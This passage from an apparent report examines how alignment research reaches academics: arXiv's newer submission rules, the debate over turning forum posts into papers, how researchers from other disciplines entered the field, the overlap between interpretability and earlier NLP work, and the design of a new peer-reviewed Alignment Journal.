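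### What arXiv requires now

This advice is several years old, and arXiv has since become stricter, mainly because AI tools make papers so easy to produce. Four changes affect anyone turning a post into a paper.

| Date | Change | Who feels it most |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review and position papers in computer science need prior peer review | Authors of surveys and conceptual arguments |
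| January 2026 | An academic email address no longer qualifies a first-time author by itself | Academics from other disciplines |
| May 2026 | Unchecked AI output can lead to a one-year ban | Authors who convert posts with AI |
| October 2026 | Two submissions a month per submitter | Prolific authors and anyone submitting for others |

According to *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv's computer science section now takes literature surveys and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. The Decoder notes that these papers were never officially among the types arXiv accepts, but moderators used to let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers, including those on AI's effects on society, are unaffected.

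This rule matters a lot for forum writing. A post reporting an experiment can still become a preprint, but an introduction to a debate, or an argument that a certain kind of AI would be dangerous, may count as a review or a position paper. Those are the posts an academic from another field would most want in citable form. The rule also covers the "Computers and Society" section that Dan H recommended for conceptual work, because that section is part of computer science. Reviews and position papers must now pass peer review before they can go on arXiv, so posting them there is no longer a quick substitute for it.

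The endorsement rule has changed most for newcomers with a university job. In 2022, they often needed only an academic email address. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. People who have already posted in the same disciplinary section are exempt. The change therefore won't affect a machine learning professor, but a psychologist with many journal articles may have to find someone in computer science to endorse them.

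Academics can get around this by working with a co-author. In mathematics, arXiv may endorse someone automatically if they have an institutional email address and have claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*. An academic who writes a first paper with an alignment researcher already on arXiv can also let that person submit it.

AI tools could now do much of the formatting that took Rice and Manheim so long, and arXiv allows authors to use them if they disclose it. But CERN Courier (2026) warns that a paper with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist, can get its authors suspended for a year. The related work section is therefore risky to leave to a language model, especially for somebody who doesn't know the literature well enough to spot an invented title.

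The most recent change is a limit on submissions. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from 1 October each person could submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three under consideration at once. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years before, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors was submitting many poor papers, which could delay good papers by days or weeks.

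Rejected papers count towards the limit, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out on a social network for mathematicians, but papers a co-author submits do not. Two attempts like Nanda's in the same month would now use up the author's allowance. Few academics submit more than two papers a month, so the limit just gives most of them more reason to take care with a first attempt.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the pace of published science to how much time its volunteers have, even though researchers working with AI can get from a question to a result in days. The limit hasn't reduced total submissions so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

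Other repositories may be easier to get into. One commenter on the 2022 proposal recommended PhilPapers, a philosophy index and archive with milder moderation. But SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, announced a 90-day pause on papers about AI models and theories of AI's future, unless a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted them.

### Who should bear the cost

Commenters on Krueger's 2023 post about academic publishing disagreed about whether alignment researchers should do more of it. Manheim and Byrnes had the most detailed exchange.

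Manheim argued that publication is a public good, meaning that most of the benefit goes to people other than the author. Researchers who ask whether a paper is worth their own time will therefore write too few papers. If the aim is to make AI safe, they should ask what the paper would do for the field. Manheim also worried that many authors had never written a peer-reviewed paper, so they had never learned how and weren't really weighing whether to write one.

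Byrnes replied that writing takes time away from working things out, and that for some people and projects, aiming for a machine learning conference would cut the research they finish by half or more, especially if it changed what they chose to study. He also disagreed about the incentives. Researchers get jobs, grants and status from visible signs of progress, and academics often complain that colleagues split up results or chase fashionable topics to lengthen their publication lists. More pressure to publish could bring those habits into alignment research.

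Byrnes also didn't think a paper was always the best way to reach outsiders. Anyone who can write a machine learning paper can write a blog post without forum jargon in far less time, and Byrnes expected the post to have about the same chance of reaching machine learning researchers. The point about effort is persuasive, but the one about readers is less so, because academics treated posts and papers so differently when Hobbhahn sent them both.

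Manheim and Byrnes disagreed less about preprints than about conferences. Manheim wholeheartedly recommended starting with arXiv, which brings many of the benefits without the burden of review, though also with less feedback. Byrnes thought arXiv was a great choice in some cases for authors who want the look and citability of a paper. They still disagreed about how many authors currently make the wrong decision.

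#### A break-even example

The disagreement is easier to see with rough numbers. Suppose converting a post takes its authors 100 hours, and each reader of the paper saves two hours compared with working through the post and its links. The 100 hours are close to the times reported for conversions, but the two hours are a guess, because nobody has measured the saving.

readers needed = author hours ÷ hours saved per reader = 100 ÷ 2 = 50

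With 50 readers, the field as a whole breaks even, because readers save as many hours as the authors spend. With 200 readers, it saves 400 hours for the authors' 100. Either way, the authors lose 100 hours and gain only whatever credit they receive, which is Manheim's point about public goods.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Readers needed |
|---|---|
| 100 hours to convert, two hours saved per reader | 50 |
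| 150 hours to convert, as for the agent foundations paper | 75 |
| Each reader saves only half an hour | 200 |
| AI tools reduce the conversion to 40 hours | 20 |
| An hour of the authors' time is worth three of a reader's | 150 |

The last row is a simple version of Byrnes's objection. A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of full-time research, and if only a few people can do that research, the field may lose more than the readers gain. But the calculation includes only the time saved by people who would otherwise have read the post. It leaves out an economist who would have closed the post after a few seconds but reads the paper, and such readers are the main reason to convert a post for established academics.

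The Goodhart paper had 57 citations when Manheim reported, so it probably had well over 50 readers. The agent foundations paper may not have reached 50 by then. Authors can't know in advance how many people will read a paper, but they can start by turning posts that other researchers already cite or keep asking about into papers.

Authors don't have to do all the work themselves. The 2022 proposal suggested paying freelancers or asking an organisation's communications staff to help with formatting, and a commenter on Krueger's post wondered whether somebody could convert the best posts as a full-time job. That person would soon be faster than researchers doing it for the first time. Each author would still need to check the argument and the references. They would also have to submit the paper themselves, since arXiv now limits submitters to two papers a month and might be suspicious of someone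 submitting other people's work.

Krueger wanted funders to push researchers towards academic publication. One commenter asked why that was necessary when thousands of academics already get paid to write papers, and what a dozen more would add. Somebody answered that those academics aren't paid to write on the right subjects. A funder could meet some of Byrnes's objection by paying someone else to turn posts into papers, so that the researcher gives up days instead of weeks.

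## Accounts from researchers who came from other disciplines

Researchers who came to alignment from neuroscience, psychology, mathematics and physics have described how they found the field and what they thought of it. Most of these accounts are short comments or passages in interviews, so they can't show how common an experience is. They describe what happened after someone opened a first post, and whether that person stayed often depended on something other than the post.

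### Neuroscience and psychology

The most favourable account comes from a neuroscientist who had just moved to publishing on LessWrong and commented on Krueger's 2023 post about academic publishing. They found the forum far better than a journal on the whole, and thought other disciplines should copy it. They thought it absurd to wait for peer review when readers could respond in the comments, and that public comments gave readers much more analysis for the same effort. They treated rigour as a separate problem, which forums could solve by labelling posts as long, careful work or quick sketches.

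According to this commenter, someone had suggested nearly the same system for neuroscience in about 2003, partly to give reviewers credit for their work, but the discipline was too set in its ways to switch. The comment doesn't mention the author's career stage, or whether leaving journals had cost them anything with employers. It also used the phrase "AF style publication", and a reader from outside academia had to ask what that meant after a web search didn't help. (AF is the Alignment Forum.)

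Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made his ideas known to neuroscientists without publishing peer-reviewed papers for them. He had spent barely half his time on neuroscience and was confident that spending those hours on papers would have reached fewer people, though he had no way to check.

Manheim noted that Byrnes also had a PhD, and thought early-career researchers without one would struggle to be taken seriously unless they had published something. Established academics already have a publication record, so they may find it easier than most forum authors to do what Byrnes did, at least among colleagues who know their name.

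Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who recognised much of Hobbhahn's account, was less encouraging. He had also taught two weeks on AI safety in a course for more than 60 undergraduates. His colleagues in psychology, anthropology, economics and genetics were often excited to hear that AI should be aligned with human values, because many of them study those values. Then they asked whether people in AI safety would respect their expertise and want to work with them. Miller felt he had to answer "Probably not", because people in the field treated technical knowledge of machine learning as a requirement for joining.

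Clearer posts wouldn't have changed that answer. An anthropologist could understand every word of a sequence and still conclude, perhaps correctly, that nobody there wanted an anthropologist. But someone who worked for PIBBSS, which runs a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, replied in the comments that it aimed to attract such people. Miller had never heard of PIBBSS and signed up for its newsletter.

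He raised a related problem in a comment on a guide to entering alignment, which he thought was mainly for young adults. He wrote that professors bring assumptions from their discipline and may have to unlearn some of them. A psychologist would probably make different mistakes from an economist or a moral philosopher. The guide's author was unsure that much of the advice would change for experienced people, but admitted that the guide didn't cover this kind of mistake and knew of no material for mid-career or late-career researchers.

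### Outsiders who stayed to complain

The commenter who objected to how LessWrong users wrote about complex systems had visited the site occasionally for years and posted for almost a year. They saw "breath-taking ignorance of existing work in relevant fields" there. They couldn't follow the mathematics but thought the subject extremely important, and were frustrated that the authors didn't seem to intend to show the work to outsiders. They suspected that many users considered themselves the cleverest person in the room, as those users might once have been at school.

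A second sympathetic outsider thought publishing was only one symptom of the alignment community's insularity. In this outsider's view, people in and around the community mixed mostly with each other, even socially, and so wasted time reinventing things that were common knowledge elsewhere. Both outsiders kept reading and writing on the forum anyway, which is unusual for people with such a low opinion of its habits.

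The people in machine learning who found forum articles too vague to judge had also never heard of the author. They assumed there was a reason for that, and that journals had reasons for rejecting the work. The commenter who had shown them the articles thought a researcher who never publishes formally can't get jobs, grants or conference invitations. The commenter also thought that scientists who come across the work suspect the author either lacks basic skills or doesn't respect theirs.

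This commenter criticized academic publishing for its fees, delays, pressure to divide work into tiny papers, and reviewers who demand citations of their own research. They still wanted forum authors to seek out scientists, who can often say quickly that an idea won't work in practice or that their field already discusses it under another name.

Krueger has described a harsher reaction. According to Transformer, he wrote on LessWrong that some established academics think its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little and are very sure of themselves. In this account, the academics came to think so because people on the site confidently made unsupported claims about how future AI would reason. Academics who think this will probably not read further posts, whatever their format.

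### Mathematicians and physicists

Daniel Murfet read some of the field's best-known writing years before it had much effect on him. In an interview he gave while a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, he recalled reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014. He found it underwhelming, a classification of dangers without much content. He had also read some of Yudkowsky's posts, but AI safety still didn't seem like something for him to work on.

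Murfet came to deep learning through logic and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In 2019 he read a paper from the Chinese company Baidu showing that models improve predictably with scale, and he began to think that machines might eventually reason as well as people. Almost every mathematician he knew considered deep learning a fad, and most of them thought he was insane when he tried to explain what the paper might mean.

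An essay on scaling by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, which Murfet and his interviewer dated to 2020, "jolted me out of my complacency", he said. One of his students, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, later prompted him to read more of the alignment literature. The informal essay affected Murfet in a way that a widely reviewed book had not. This may be because of timing, since he already accepted the essay's main premise when he read it but had not yet accepted it when he read the book.

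Murfet had the same experience with a formal text. Years earlier, he had opened Sumio Watanabe's book on algebraic geometry and statistical learning and, by his own account, didn't get it at all. He went back to it after reading about scaling, and it became one of the two books that have influenced him most as a mathematician. It sets out singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of statistics general enough to apply to neural networks. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), a podcast interview, he said his group had used the theory to study deep learning first and alignment only more recently.

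Murfet left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, according to *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He has since taken on an editorial role at the planned alignment journal.

Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded Timaeus, finished a master's degree in theoretical physics in 2021 and spent a year at a health start-up. On Manifold, the physicist Stephen Hsu's podcast, Hoogland described being a regular LessWrong reader at the time and named Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as the main influences. The turning point was a place on the MATS programme, which pairs newcomers with a mentor for two or three months. Hoogland was not an established academic and had no professorship to leave or colleagues to persuade. For Hoogland, the forums seem to have worked much as their founders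 hoped, whereas Murfet needed a research problem in his own discipline and a student who knew the literature.

The best-known recent arrival is Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal in July 2026 at 38. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he has moved his research towards AI safety and stopped taking graduate students, because he expects AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. The profile doesn't mention LessWrong or what he read. One known personal connection is Andrew Critch, an old friend from maths camp who co-wrote Tsimerman's 2025 paper on ways in which AI could kill nearly everyone.

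Judging from one thread, LessWrong users had little to do with it. One user learned from a published interview that Tsimerman was worried about extinction and suggested that people contact him. Another, who had no particular credentials, planned to write to him and asked whether anyone had a real connection.

Nichols (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports that Tsimerman was joining OpenAI because he thought a machine learning laboratory was the best place to work on safety. In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that the institute will skip peer review when necessary and publish lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman has therefore chosen informal publishing for its speed, though as a Fields medallist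 he needs journal articles less than most academics do.

#### A physicist who left and came back

The most useful account for judging the forums is *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a December 2025 blog post by a doctoral researcher with a background in statistical physics. The researcher had followed AI safety in 2021 and 2022 and admired some of the interpretability papers. Then the PhD took up more time, the LessWrong posts they skimmed "were failing to capture my attention", and they stopped following the field closely.

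Several years later, at a workshop on AI and physics, the physicist met Mike Winer, a postdoc who also worked with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley. They discovered they had acquaintances in common. Winer soon gave a talk at Yale, the two had dinner, and Winer invited the physicist to visit ARC for two weeks.

Before the visit, the physicist already knew about one of ARC's ideas, the problem of getting a model to report information it has but leaves out of its answers. The idea had made sense as philosophy, but the physicist couldn't turn it into an experiment. During the visit, researchers explained ARC's newer aim of understanding a model's workings well enough to predict its behaviour at least as accurately as testing it on many inputs would.

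Testing alone can't rule out very rare disasters. It might establish that a model does something catastrophic on at most one input in a million, but that isn't reassuring if billions of people use it for years. Suppose instead that researchers could prove that a catastrophe needs three independent conditions, A, B and C, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰:

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(A) × P(B) × P(C) < 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

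No one could run enough tests to show that directly. The physicist compared the approach to how engineers calculate the chance that a bridge will fail. The daily work was more concrete than the physicist had expected, and ARC supplied small problems that suited someone trained in statistical physics. The physicist hoped to continue with them after going home.

They also recommended a "really nice" blog post by Eric Neyman that explains the research programme, so blog posts had evidently not been the obstacle. With this one, they had a person to ask, a reason to read it and a problem to work on.

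### Language processing and mechanistic interpretability

Established academics were already working on interpretability when alignment researchers entered the field. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) is a history of the dispute between the two groups, written from the academics' side. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

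Academics in that field had been publishing studies of what happens inside language models since about 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at the field's conferences. The main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added a section for such work in 2020.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, in a series of online articles about image models that he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI. He wanted to distinguish their method, which traces how groups of a model's components work together, from the usual practice of highlighting the pixels that most affected a model's answer. The method was new for image models, but when Olah and others moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where people already had similar aims and methods.

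Many who followed them came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they thought understanding language models could reduce the risk of extinction. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and other blogs, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops, and little of it on arXiv or at conferences. Some people in the alignment community opposed publishing it, in case it helped companies build more powerful AI.

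Many language-processing researchers therefore didn't know this community existed. The newcomers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Reading lists in popular mechanistic interpretability tutorials often started with papers from 2021 or 2022, so someone who learned the subject from them could easily miss the earlier papers.

Saphra and Wiegreffe list many overlaps between the two literatures, including these:

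| Method | What it involves | Earlier work | Later mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Training a small model to read information, such as grammar, from a larger model's internal state | From 2016 | Probes for other concepts, 2023–24 |
| Activation patching | Replacing part of a model's internal state to see how its answer changes | Two papers from 2020 | A popular 2022 guide credited a paper from that year |
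| Sparse features | Describing an internal state with a few active features out of many | 2018 | Very popular from 2023 |
| Vector arithmetic | Adding or subtracting directions that stand for meanings | 2013, with individual words | Steering a model's behaviour, 2022–23 |

Researchers who miss the earlier work can make mistakes as well as assign credit unfairly. In 2018 and 2019, language-processing researchers found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from those of a trained model. This means a probe can appear to work without revealing what the model has learned. Researchers developed better baselines in response, and someone who doesn't know about them may have to rediscover the problem.

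The complaints became public after mechanistic interpretability researchers started publishing at academic conferences. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, who co-founded BlackboxNLP, welcomed a new paper on reading and controlling language models but complained that it ignored about five years of related research. Others wrote that particular findings weren't new.

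These accounts are mostly social media posts, and nobody has counted how often mechanistic papers omit relevant work compared with other machine learning papers. Some of the mechanistic work was also new. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic's researchers with going beyond earlier studies by showing how pairs of components combine to continue a repeated pattern. If "A B" has appeared in a text and "A" comes up again, one component finds the earlier "A" and another helps the model predict "B". The result excited the language-processing researchers too.

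#### What the newcomers answered, and what happened next

Nanda wrote in his 2022 guide that the field felt distinct because of its culture and research taste, but he didn't draw a strict technical line. At a BlackboxNLP panel in 2023, he conceded that his community had begun to take general machine learning conferences seriously, but not those specializing in language processing. ACL's preprint rules had discouraged submissions, and ACL changed them in 2024.

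Many academics in language processing also adopted the newcomers' label, "mechanistic interpretability", for their own work. Students wanted to work on the subject, and charities connected with effective altruism had put millions of dollars into it. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention free pizza at student societies as another attraction. They suggest that by 2024 "mechanistic" was often a better guide to who had written a paper than to the method it used.

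By then the two groups were speaking at each other's meetings, and some mechanistic researchers had started using tools from linguistics. About two years after Krueger's post appeared, someone who reviewed it saw significant movement towards clearer writing and academic publication in the wider alignment community too.

Saphra and Wiegreffe warned that the alignment community could lose interest in mechanistic interpretability and withdraw some of its generous funding. In December 2025, Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work in the field.

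Because the newcomers published on forums, the academics best placed to correct them mostly didn't see their work for about two years. But the movement brought those academics students, grants and a much larger audience, and it might have grown more slowly if its members had waited for conference reviewers.

### People who leave without writing about it

Someone who opens LessWrong, dislikes it and goes back to their own research has little reason to write about the experience, least of all on LessWrong. People who stayed are far more likely to write about it. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 academics look at a forum and 80 never return. If half of the 20 who stay eventually write about it, but only two of the 80 who left do so, then ten of the twelve published accounts come from people who stayed. A reader who counted those accounts would think most of the academics had stayed, when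 only 20 of the 100 did.

The physicist who lost interest in LessWrong posts was nearly one of the silent 80, since there would probably be no account if Winer had not been at that workshop. Interviews also tend to miss people who lose interest, because journalists profile mathematicians who move into AI safety, not those who read a couple of posts and return to their own field.

There is some bias in the other direction, because many of the critical comments appeared under a post that criticised alignment researchers for not publishing, which attracted people with the same complaint. Even so, these critics cared enough about alignment to join the discussion.

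Studies of the field often have a similar problem. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with people in AI safety and acknowledges that everyone approached for them already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Finding out why others left would require asking a random sample of academics, including some who looked at the forums once and did not return.

Lawyers and economists seem to have left few accounts of how they met the alignment literature, and philosophers such as Thornley have mostly written about the arguments rather than how they came to the field. The closest thing from economics is a disagreement in the comments on Krueger's post about the work of Robin Hanson, an economist with about 100 academic publications, two major books and some 3,000 blog posts. One reader thought the blog posts were obviously Hanson's biggest contribution, since hardly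 anyone he had influenced could name his first article on prediction markets. Hanson has argued that amateurs tend to lose their early lead because they rely on informal conversation and agreement within a small group, so their work appeals to fewer people and for less time.

### Format, money and personal contact

It is hard to tell how much the format of the writing mattered in any of these cases. Murfet had a student who knew the literature, Tsimerman had a friend who worked on AI risk, and Hoogland had a fellowship. Each might have entered the field just as easily if all alignment research had appeared in journals.

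Two cases allow a rough comparison. The physicist read blog posts both before and after meeting Winer, so the format stayed much the same, but the physicist's interest returned only after the meeting. In interpretability, newcomers switched from forums to conferences, but academics kept complaining that the newcomers ignored earlier work, and the paper Belinkov criticised was a formal one. Writing a formal paper evidently doesn't make authors read another field's literature, although it does make someone from that field more likely to notice and object.

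Funding and jobs also affect entry, independently of how the field publishes. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field depend on private donors. An academic whose laboratory runs on federal grants has to find another funder before working on the subject, however well they understand it. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, which suggests that mentors and a clear route into paid work attract many people, though mostly early in their careers.

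Mathematicians are now setting up ways for their colleagues to enter the field that depend less on finding the right online posts. Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* announced two months of activity on the subject at the end of 2025, with Murfet as one of three organisers. Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* is a graduate course for 2026–27 that covers power-seeking and whether an AI would accept correction, which people had discussed on the forums for years. Its suggested reading includes a textbook and university lecture notes. Tsimerman's institute plans to start its first full research semester in January 2027, with seminars to teach newcomers the existing theories. Mathematicians who attend will be able to ask others in person about blog posts they don't understand.

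## A new journal that borrows from the forums

Murfet is a senior editor of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal for alignment theory that a small team announced in 2026. The founders want to combine the speed and openness of a forum with the review and permanent record that universities recognise.

In September 2026, the Alignment Journal began inviting submissions of selected papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. As of early December, the team doesn't seem to have announced open submissions or any accepted or published papers. The only evidence on how the journal might work comes from its rules and two earlier trials at conferences.

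### What the founders want to fix

The managing editors, Jess Riedel of NTT Research and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national IT laboratory, are leading the launch. They and three co-authors, including Murfet, explained in April why they thought no existing venue was good enough. Their plan, *An Alignment Journal*, goes through the alternatives:

| Venue | What the founders like | What they object to |
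|---|---|---|
| Traditional journals | The best are thorough, and institutions respect them | Slow, expensive, conservative and often unfamiliar with alignment |
| Machine learning conferences | Prestige and some strong alignment papers | Rushed reviewers and little support for work outside computer science |
| Workshops | Some high-quality research | Poor filtering, high travel costs and no formal publication |
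| Forums, preprints and company reports | Very fast, with deep scrutiny of a few papers | Uneven feedback, which academia doesn't reward experts for giving |

The founders chose a journal over a conference partly because authors could submit at any time. They also wanted experts from neighbouring disciplines to review papers, whereas conferences tend to recruit reviewers from the people submitting.

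*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an earlier post about the alignment conference that led to the journal, lists the academics' familiar complaints alongside those of alignment researchers. Some of these researchers think academics are slow, obsessed with credentials and reluctant to criticise misleading work in public. The organisers saw substantial truth in many complaints on both sides.

### Two trial runs

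The first ILIAD conference, in 2024, had about 120 attendees, and the organisers published nine of its papers. Publication took more than eight months, a delay the organisers called "silly". They had assigned each author two random submissions to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

For the second conference, ODYSSEY, in August 2025, they offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per accepted paper could earn another $100 for writing a short public assessment called a reviewer abstract. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, plus the $100 for the abstract, the total came to about $850 a paper.

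The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to reply in the discussions after the conference. The founders thought it might help to pay reviewers for the whole exchange, not just the first report. They also recognised that the conference deadline, rather than the money, might have kept the first reports on time. They had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording of the reviewer abstracts, but there was very little conflict.

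By April 2026 they had not yet paid the reviewers or surveyed them about the scheme. They also had no unpaid group for comparison, so the trial can't show whether payment improved the reviews.

### From submission to publication

Authors first have to post their paper, under their own names, on arXiv or one of four other repositories, such as PhilPapers. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate repository doesn't allow. That could help anyone who writes a conceptual argument, since arXiv's computer science section now rejects position papers that haven't passed peer review.

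A senior editor then leads the review or, more often, recruits another editor to lead it. Editors reject unsuitable papers at this stage. The Alignment Journal is developing an AI tool to point out mistakes that an editor can quickly confirm. If the tool proves accurate, it might later return papers directly to authors, who could fix any real problems and resubmit.

Papers that pass this check appear on the journal's homepage while under review. Researchers can volunteer to review any that interest them, and the editor decides whether they have the expertise. The founders borrowed this idea from forums, where people comment because they care about the subject. But the public listing also lets anyone notice when a paper never comes out, and infer that the editors rejected it or the authors withdrew it. Academics used to private rejections may dislike this, although the founders say feedback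 so far has been more positive than negative.

Editors will also use language models to look for reviewers. Some existing tools infer which papers are related mainly from citations, so they can miss two groups that study the same thing under different names and never cite each other. Language-processing researchers and alignment researchers were in roughly that position when both studied the inside of language models. With a language model, editors might spot the overlap and find someone in one group to review the other's paper. The founders have only anecdotal evidence that editors find the models' suggestions useful. If editors do, the suggestions could bring academics who have not yet written about alignment into the field as reviewers, and help authors learn about earlier work in time to cite it.

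Reviewers know who the authors are but remain anonymous to them. Reviewers can ask about something they don't understand before writing a full report. After that, they and the authors discuss the paper confidentially, in a format the founders describe as close to a private forum. The editor moderates the discussion and ends it when it stops being worth people's time.

Everyone may use AI, but reviewers have to disclose it. The journal may also buy a specialised AI report, at about $30 a paper, which reviewers would see only after submitting their own reviews. In a large trial at the AAAI conference, people rated AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, but often complained that they were poor at judging novelty and significance, so the journal will still need people to make those judgments.

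The editors accept papers that are correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems, and are the best thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They don't insist on strict novelty, so an economist could submit a paper that translates a forum debate into the language of mechanism design (the study of how to set rules for people with competing interests) if the translation taught readers something important. The full board of senior editors hears appeals, and an adviser may act as an ombudsman for complaints against editors.

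Under the April plan, authors whose paper was rejected could publish the review discussion if they thought it unfair, but the reviewers would stay anonymous. If the editors accepted a paper, they would normally reveal the reviewers' names.

Each published paper becomes a permanent version of record with a DOI, a fixed identifier that other authors can cite. In 2025 the organisers were considering letting authors update their papers almost instantly after publication, as on a forum, while keeping the reviewed version available. The 2026 rules don't allow such updates. Authors can't publish the same work in another journal or at a conference, though they can submit a much expanded version of a conference paper. The founders plan to charge neither authors nor readers.

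### What a reviewer abstract tells the reader

The Alignment Journal will ask one reviewer of each accepted paper to write one to three paragraphs on what the paper contains, its strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it. The other reviewers can sign these paragraphs too.

An ODYSSEY paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory shows how this could help an outsider. The theory roughly tells an agent to follow the plan it would have chosen before making any observations. Demski's abstract mostly placed the paper among earlier work by alignment researchers. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained that the paper tried to define a "fair" decision problem, meaning one that can penalise an agent only for its pattern of decisions. He also warned that the proofs relied on strong assumptions and that the framework suited updateless theories better than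 their rivals. Herrmann's comments could help a decision theorist decide whether to read the paper before looking up all the earlier work.

Another reviewer called a result by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson about random neural networks a "fairly straightforward extension of known results", though still useful. Authors rarely say that about their own papers, and newcomers can't learn it from karma or conference acceptance.

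Reviewers may have to soften some criticism, because authors can withdraw their paper if they can't get the wording changed. The ODYSSEY instructions also told reviewers to describe specific problems rather than give an overall verdict, so that readers could judge for themselves. That suits readers who can tell whether a problem is serious, but it may not be enough for someone new to alignment.

### Paying reviewers

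The founders expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. They offered this formula as a starting point:

payment = quality multiplier × ($100 + $20 × pages) + speed bonus + abstract bonus

The multiplier is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise. Reviewers get $100 for each week they beat the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract. Appendices don't count as pages. The founders give two examples for a 20-page paper:

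| | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, plus the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

They think it reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, including salaries, so review would add 1.5% to 6%. Open-access journals often charge authors $1,000 to $5,000 just to publish.

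The founders acknowledge that paying reviewers could weaken their goodwill, start arguments about which reviews were excellent, or tempt editors to favour friends. Other academics might see it as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some people couldn't accept the money, including most staff of the UK AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories, and foreign graduate students on education visas. The journal would let them choose a charity to receive it instead, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive. They say they will change or abandon the payments if these do more harm than good.

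### The board and the scope

The eight senior editors decide what to publish. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT; Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London; Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford engineering professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind; and Vanessa Kosoy, who develops mathematical theories of safe agents outside a university. The seven advisers, who don't normally handle papers, include the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and Tsimerman. An established academic is likely to recognise at least one of these names, but less likely to recognise those of many forum authors.

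The editors are mainly interested in claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. These could be theorems, formal frameworks or conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". That requirement would please the machine learning researchers who found forum articles too vague to judge. The editors also want more negative results, including counterexamples and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain the failure.

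Several kinds of paper will usually be rejected without review:

- interpretability findings without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can do, or tend to do, that add no theory
- new benchmarks and datasets
- training methods whose main support is better performance
- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
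- surveys without deep synthesis

The journal therefore suits some academics better than others. Its scope includes work by mathematicians, decision theorists, statistical physicists, moral philosophers and economists who work on game theory. They have the most to gain, because the big machine learning conferences publish so little of this work. Someone who runs experiments on language models will often do better at those conferences, though the journal also invites rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems.

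At launch, the editors are unlikely to review papers on cognitive science, mathematical psychology, human-AI interaction, security engineering, or the ethics, governance and social effects of AI. A psychologist such as Miller, or a lawyer who studies AI regulation, would have to publish elsewhere. The journal's parent organisation also runs the PIBBSS fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, so the gap probably reflects who the editors are more than a lack of interest. The editors say the scope will change as the board grows.

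### Objections and answers

One philosophically minded commenter on the announcements asked about speculative work on questions that nobody yet knows how to state clearly. Riedel replied that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it, and that even a slight reputation for softness could hurt a new technical journal. But Riedel also saw no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered. The published scope includes moral philosophy and metaethics, but the demand for precision would probably rule out much of what the commenter had in mind.

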